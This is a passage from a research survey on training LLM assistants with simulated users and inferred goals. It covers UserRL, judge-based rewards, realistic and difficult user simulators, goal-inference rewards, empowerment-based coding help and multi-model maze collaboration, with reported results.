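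In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) built eight training environments along similar lines. In one, TravelGym, a simulated traveller has hidden preferences, and the assistant can ask questions, search for options and recommend one. Suh, Raj and colleagues used more open-ended requests in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They took the intents from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

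| Assistance game | Laidlaw and colleagues' sketch | TravelGym | Suh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal θ | Task description | Travel preferences | Short summary of what a real user wanted |
| Human's policy | Language model playing the user | Language model guided by rules | One of several simulated users |
| Assistant's actions | Messages | Questions, searches, recommendations | Messages |
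| Reward | Judge's decision on whether the task is complete | Rules that check the assistant's progress and choice | Average rating from two judges |

Both studies train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each task, the assistant has several separate conversations with the simulated user. If conversation i earns a score Rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in that group. Training makes the assistant's replies more likely if they came from conversations with above-average scores, and less likely otherwise.

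An assistance game models users only loosely, because the human in the game knows θ from the start. Real users often discover what they want by reacting to a draft.

Some UserRL environments aren't assistance games. In PersuadeGym, the agent earns reward by changing the simulated user's opinion. In TelepathyGym, it has to guess what the user is thinking of, which is a hidden fact rather than something the user wants done.

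Qian and colleagues trained agents in five environments, including TravelGym and PersuadeGym, and held out three others for testing. The agents first imitated conversations by GPT-4o, then trained with reinforcement learning. A 4-billion-parameter model's TravelGym score rose from 0.14 to 0.51. Its gains in the held-out environments were smaller. It guessed 25 of 41 answers correctly in TelepathyGym, up from 20, and 108 of 125 in SearchGym, where it looks up answers to general questions, up from 107.

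The same model guessed 32 of the 41 answers when people replaced GPT-4o as the user. GPT-4o had mostly replied "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people treated the task as a cooperative game and volunteered hints. The improvement therefore came from the people, as it did when players learned to work around inflexible Overcooked agents.

### When the reward is a rating

Suppose someone asks for a program that converts dates, and the assistant writes one that fails on 29 February. A hidden test that includes leap days would catch the error. A judge who has only the summary "convert dates in a spreadsheet" might miss it, and a user who tries two ordinary dates would be satisfied. Of these three sources of reward, only the hidden test is sure to give a correct program a higher reward than the faulty one.

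Suh and colleagues' judges see both the user's intent and the conversation, while the assistant sees only the conversation. The intent resembles the hidden goal in an assistance game, but an intent such as "rewrite a text concisely" doesn't specify how concise the text should be or what tone it should have. The judges have to apply their own standards for these, so an assistant can learn the judges' taste in prose as a fixed value, no matter how many different intents it is trained on.

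*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) has the simulated user rate each reply instead of a separate judge. Before writing its next message, the simulator produces a private thought, a rating from 1 to 5, a note on whether the assistant followed instructions, a reaction and a few words of feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the training examples by inferring what real WildChat users had probably thought at about 239,000 points in their conversations.

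Private ratings can capture dissatisfaction that users don't express. In one example, the assistant has misunderstood a request, and the user writes only "try something different". But the simulator's private thoughts cover only problems that a user could realistically notice. If the user wouldn't notice a leap-day bug, for example, the bug shouldn't lower the simulator's rating.

Naous and colleagues compared the simulators' ratings with those that people gave in 909 conversations about maths and document writing. The correlation was between 0.38 and 0.40, depending on the size of the simulator, compared with between 0.24 and 0.34 for models of the same sizes that had only been prompted to play a user. The improvement was statistically significant for the two smaller sizes but not for the largest. Even the higher correlations are modest, so an assistant trained on these ratings learns from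 rough estimates of the ratings people would give.

Naous and colleagues then trained a small assistant and tested it on WildBench, a set of difficult real requests with a checklist for each. The assistant met 29% of the checklist items before training and 41.4% after training on the simulator's own ratings. It met 41.1% when a separate judge rated the training conversations with the same simulator, and 39.8% when a separate judge rated conversations with an ordinary role-playing model. The 41.4% and 41.1% results differ by less than the variation between test runs, but 41.4% exceeds the role-playing result by more than twice that variation. Using the simulator's ratings instead of a separate judge's also cut the computation needed for training by more than half.

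### Which simulated user to train with

Suh and colleagues varied the simulated user while holding the judges and the training algorithm fixed. The first simulator was a language model told to play a person with a given intent. A second version began with a real user's opening message, and a third was given a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user. The fourth was a model fine-tuned to predict what real WildChat users wrote next.

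They trained a separate copy of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with each simulator. They then tested the assistants on WildBench and with a new simulator, fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations. The last column gives the judges' ratings in that second test, out of 100:

| Simulated user in training | WildBench items met | Wins against the original assistant on WildBench | Rating with the new simulator |
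|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 51% | – | 61 |
| Role-play | 54% | 55% | 73 |
| Role-play, real opening message | 57% | 60% | 75 |
| Role-play, random persona | 58% | 61% | 77 |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 62% | 68% | 83 |

Both tests favour the fine-tuned simulator somewhat, because WildBench and the new simulator also come from WildChat data. The trial with people is more independent. Suh and colleagues recruited 283 participants to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. For at least five turns, each participant chose between replies from two assistants, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply.

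Participants chose the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator over the original assistant 58% of the time, and over the one trained with simple role-play 57% of the time. They chose the role-play assistant over the original 51% of the time, which is within the range expected by chance. Training with a more realistic simulated user therefore produced a modest improvement.

With the new simulator, the judges rated the role-play assistant 12 points higher than the original assistant, but human participants had no clear preference between the two. The disagreement may come partly from the tasks, since the participants only did writing. But if the judges reward qualities that people don't care about, a higher training score is weak evidence that an assistant is more helpful.

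Using a larger model to role-play the user didn't significantly improve the resulting assistant, but using a larger fine-tuned simulator did, raising the share of WildBench items met to 65%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without behaving more like a real user.

Fine-tuning the simulator mattered much less in Naous and colleagues' experiments. A separate judge found that the assistant met 40.6% of the checklist items after training with an ordinary fine-tuned simulator, less than one percentage point more than after training with a role-playing simulator. The simulated conversations all began with a real user's message, which may explain part of the difference from Suh and colleagues' results. Naous and colleagues also used smaller simulators and assistants.

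### Simulating difficult users

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, argue that ordinary language models make unrealistically easy users because their developers trained them to be helpful and explicit. In customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, one agent succeeded 64% of the time with real users and 82% to 84% of the time with leading language models playing the user. With two smaller models playing the user, its success rate fell to about 48%.

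This seems to conflict with the guessing games, in which people were easier partners than GPT-4o. The results probably differ because players in a guessing game want to give useful clues, while customers may leave out details or lose patience. A simulator can therefore be too easy a partner in one kind of task and too hard in another.

To build a more realistic simulated user, Phan and colleagues first trained a model on the human side of real conversations. They then taught it to reason privately before replying, using data in which people had explained why they sent each message and how they reacted to the answer. Finally, they rewarded it for showing 13 kinds of difficult behaviour at suitable moments. These included hiding some of its criteria, gradually changing its requirements and refusing to answer clarifying questions.

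They froze this simulator and trained an agent with it in the eight-environment setting from UserRL, again holding out three environments for testing. They trained another agent with GPT-5.5 playing the user, then tested both agents with nine simulated users that neither had trained with. The agent trained with the new simulator scored higher with all nine, by 1.5 to 4.6 points, and averaged 29.5 compared with 26.1.

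A further method used the simulator's private thoughts to coach the agent. After a conversation, a coaching model reads one of the agent's replies, the thought it prompted and the user's next message. It then writes a short note on how the reply could have been better. A copy of the agent scores the original reply with the note in view, and each word x in the reply gets the weight

g = σ( β [ log π(x | history, note) − log π(x | history) ] ),

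where π gives the probability of the word, β is a constant and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training reinforces words more strongly if the note makes them more likely. The finished agent never sees a note, just as AssistanceZero never sees the plan of the house. Coaching raised the average score to 31.1, again with an improvement for all nine users.

The nine results are less independent than they look, because they seem to compare the same few trained agents, and an agent that happened to have a better training run would probably win with every user. The users were also all language models. Suh and colleagues' role-play assistant had improved with an unfamiliar simulator too, but people didn't prefer it.

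Phan and colleagues' result is mainly evidence of robustness to new user behaviour. The 13 behaviours change how or when a user reveals a goal, but an agent can learn to handle evasive travellers without learning to serve travellers whose wishes are unlike any it has encountered.

### New preferences and real people

A persona can change how a simulated user behaves, what it wants, or both. If every impatient user in training wanted a short answer, an assistant could learn to recognise impatience and shorten its replies. It would then fail an impatient person who wanted a thorough report. Suh and colleagues drew the persona at random for each conversation, which should prevent such shortcuts. Assistants trained with personas did better than those trained with simple role-play, but that doesn't show they were better at inferring goals.

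None of these studies clearly tests a preference that was absent from training. Suh and colleagues set some intents aside for testing, but these came from the same collection as the training intents. The held-out environments in UserRL test generalisation to new tasks rather than to new preferences.

Researchers could use TravelGym to test whether an assistant infers travellers' goals or only fits them to familiar types. They would train it with travellers who care about price and departure times, then introduce one who cares most about a quiet room. An assistant that fits travellers to familiar types would ask about price and times, then make its recommendation. One that infers goals should ask a more open question, or adjust its approach after the traveller complains about a hotel beside a motorway.

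The result is harder to interpret with language models because their pretraining data already includes text about people who want quiet rooms. Researchers would need to give the same test to the model as it was before training with simulated travellers. If that earlier model does just as well, the assistant's success can't be attributed to the simulated travellers. The earlier model might even do better if the training taught the assistant to ask only about price and times.

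Work on personalisation comes closer to testing new preferences because it aims to fit a model to one person's tastes. *FSPO* (2025) borrows domain randomisation from robotics, where developers vary the properties of a simulation widely so that the real world falls within the range. It generates varied synthetic preferences that are meant to cover the range of real people's preferences.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes a test of this kind of transfer with 28 volunteers. The system had learned basic preference features from synthetic data. Each volunteer chose one answer from each of 15 pairs, and the system used these choices to estimate their preferences. In 15 further comparisons per person, volunteers chose the personalised answer over GPT-4o's standard one 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

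This does more than pick the most similar synthetic user, since a person's tastes can combine the features in a new way. But it can't represent a taste that none of the features captures. The comparison also doesn't show whether the answers suited each individual or just appealed to most people. Giving each volunteer some answers personalised for somebody else would help to tell which.

*PRISM-X* (2026) includes a similar control. Its participants talk to four models side by side: an unmodified model, one tuned on everyone's pooled preferences, one tuned on the participant's own preferences, and one personalised through its instructions. Comparing the pooled and individual versions isolates the value of knowing the individual's preferences.

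Real conversations are also harder to learn from than synthetic ones. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that an additional 22% of the facts models extracted about users were problematic when the conversations were real rather than synthetic. Scores from reward models, which are trained to predict how people will rate an answer, also correlated only modestly with people's ratings of personalised replies.

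### Rewarding good explanations of behaviour

*MindZero* trains a language model to infer goals explicitly, without ever telling it the true goal. The model watches someone act and proposes several possible goals mᵢ, each with a probability qᵢ. Its reward is

R = Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ − Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ, where pᵢ = P(actions | mᵢ) P(mᵢ).

The value pᵢ is high if goal mᵢ is plausible and would explain the person's actions. The second sum is the entropy of the model's beliefs, which rewards the model for spreading probability over several goals.

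For a given list of goals, the probabilities that maximize the reward are those given by Bayes' rule, qᵢ = pᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼ. Suppose a person takes a second plate from a cupboard, and the model assigns equal prior probability to two goals, setting the table for one and setting it for two. Suppose also that the action has probability 0.1 under the first goal and 0.4 under the second. Multiplying each by the prior of 0.5 gives pᵢ values of 0.05 and 0.2, so the best beliefs are 20% and 80%, which give a reward of log 0.25, or −1.39. Certainty that the table is for two would give a lower reward of log 0.2, or −1.61.

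With the best probabilities, the reward equals log Σᵢ pᵢ, so the model also earns a higher reward by proposing goals that explain the actions better. Training can therefore improve the list of goals, unlike in the shop example, where juice was never an option. The quality of the inference still depends on P(actions | mᵢ), which comes from a planning program or another language model. If that source wrongly predicts how people pursue their goals, the reward will favour wrong explanations.

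In a simulated household, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way helped a simulated person finish tasks with a speedup of 19.1%, compared with 2.3% before training. The speedup fell to 10.3% when the model could propose only one goal. It fell to 5.2% without the entropy term, because the model became too confident too early. It fell only slightly, to 17.0%, without the prior P(mᵢ), which discourages goals that include every object in the house. Such goals can make almost any action look likely.

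Twelve people then did four household tasks. The speedup was 19.7% with the trained model, 2.6% with the same model before training and 23.4% with Gemini 3 Flash. The difference between the trained model and Gemini 3 Flash was not significant, but the trial was too small to detect a moderate difference.

These results are direct evidence that a model can learn to make useful inferences about goals from behaviour alone. The household experiments used different apartments for training and testing, but the goals came from predefined types, such as setting a table or loading a dishwasher. The test therefore shows that the model can infer familiar kinds of goal in new apartments.

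### Helping without inferring the goal

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) try to avoid having to infer a person's goals. They train an assistant to increase the person's empowerment, a measure of how much the person's actions affect what happens next. They apply this to programming, where the assistant suggests the next piece of code and the programmer accepts or rejects it.

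If the programmer's next words are easy to predict, writing them gives the programmer little control over the result. The assistant should write those words and stop when the programmer faces a real choice. To build the training data, Ellis and colleagues cut a finished program at a random point and use a language model to estimate how likely the following text is. They then find the longest continuation that satisfies

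−log₂ P(continuation | program so far) < η,

where η sets how predictable the text must be. The assistant learns to write that continuation and then stop. It needs no ratings from people and no description of what they want.

In simulations, Ellis and colleagues set η to 0.32, which requires the whole continuation to have a probability above 80%. The simulated programmer succeeded nearly three times as often as with an assistant trained on continuations chosen without regard to predictability. For the trial with people, they set η to 4, which lowers the required probability to about 6%. A continuation near this threshold can still be fairly predictable. For example, 12 word fragments that are each 80% likely have a combined probability of about 7%.

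Eighteen people each tried this assistant and an untrained one that could suggest up to 20 word fragments at a time. Neither they nor the researchers knew which was which. Fourteen said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. It made fewer and shorter suggestions, and people accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2% for the untrained assistant. They also deleted less of the text they had accepted from it. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could be due to chance.

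Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a stand-in for the person's reward in an assistance game. This keeps the assistant from confidently pursuing the wrong goal, because it has no theory of what the person wants. In the shop, such an assistant might fetch a cup and let the customer choose the drink. But it would miss the chance to bring juice to a customer who had clearly shown they wanted it.

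Empowerment can also conflict with a person's wishes, as when someone wants fewer options and asks for help blocking a gambling website. The coding assistant still relies on some inference about the user's goal, because the most likely next line depends on what the program seems to be for. All the experiments used competitive programming problems, in which much of the code may be easier to predict than in ordinary software.

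### Language models with unfamiliar partners

Language models can also work with partners they never trained with, which makes them candidates for ad hoc teamwork. Unlike the Overcooked agents, they can explain a convention before using it. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do this well. Two models received different partial maps of the same maze, each with about half the squares hidden, and had to agree on every move. The researchers did not specify a message format.

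Davidson and colleagues tested each of 32 models first alone, with both partial maps, and then with a copy of itself. Nearly all did worse with the copy. Self-play usually has the opposite problem, with agents doing well with their copies and failing with strangers. In one game, one copy of Grok 3 gave positions as row and column, and the other read them as column and row. The start and finish each had coordinates that were the same in either order, so neither copy noticed the mistake at first.

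Results depended heavily on which model spoke first. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 began and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In the opening messages that Davidson and colleagues compared, o3 explained its coordinates, stated the starting position and asked for the missing information, while GPT-4.1 mini explained only its symbols. When GPT-4.1 mini began, o3 partly copied the weaker model's style and stopped trying to establish a shared map.

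A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two weaker models, even when a weaker model took over immediately afterwards. Bringing o3 in later helped less. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Both players knew they had to reach the end of the maze, so the experiment tests whether they can agree on a language and a plan, and neither has to infer what the other wants.
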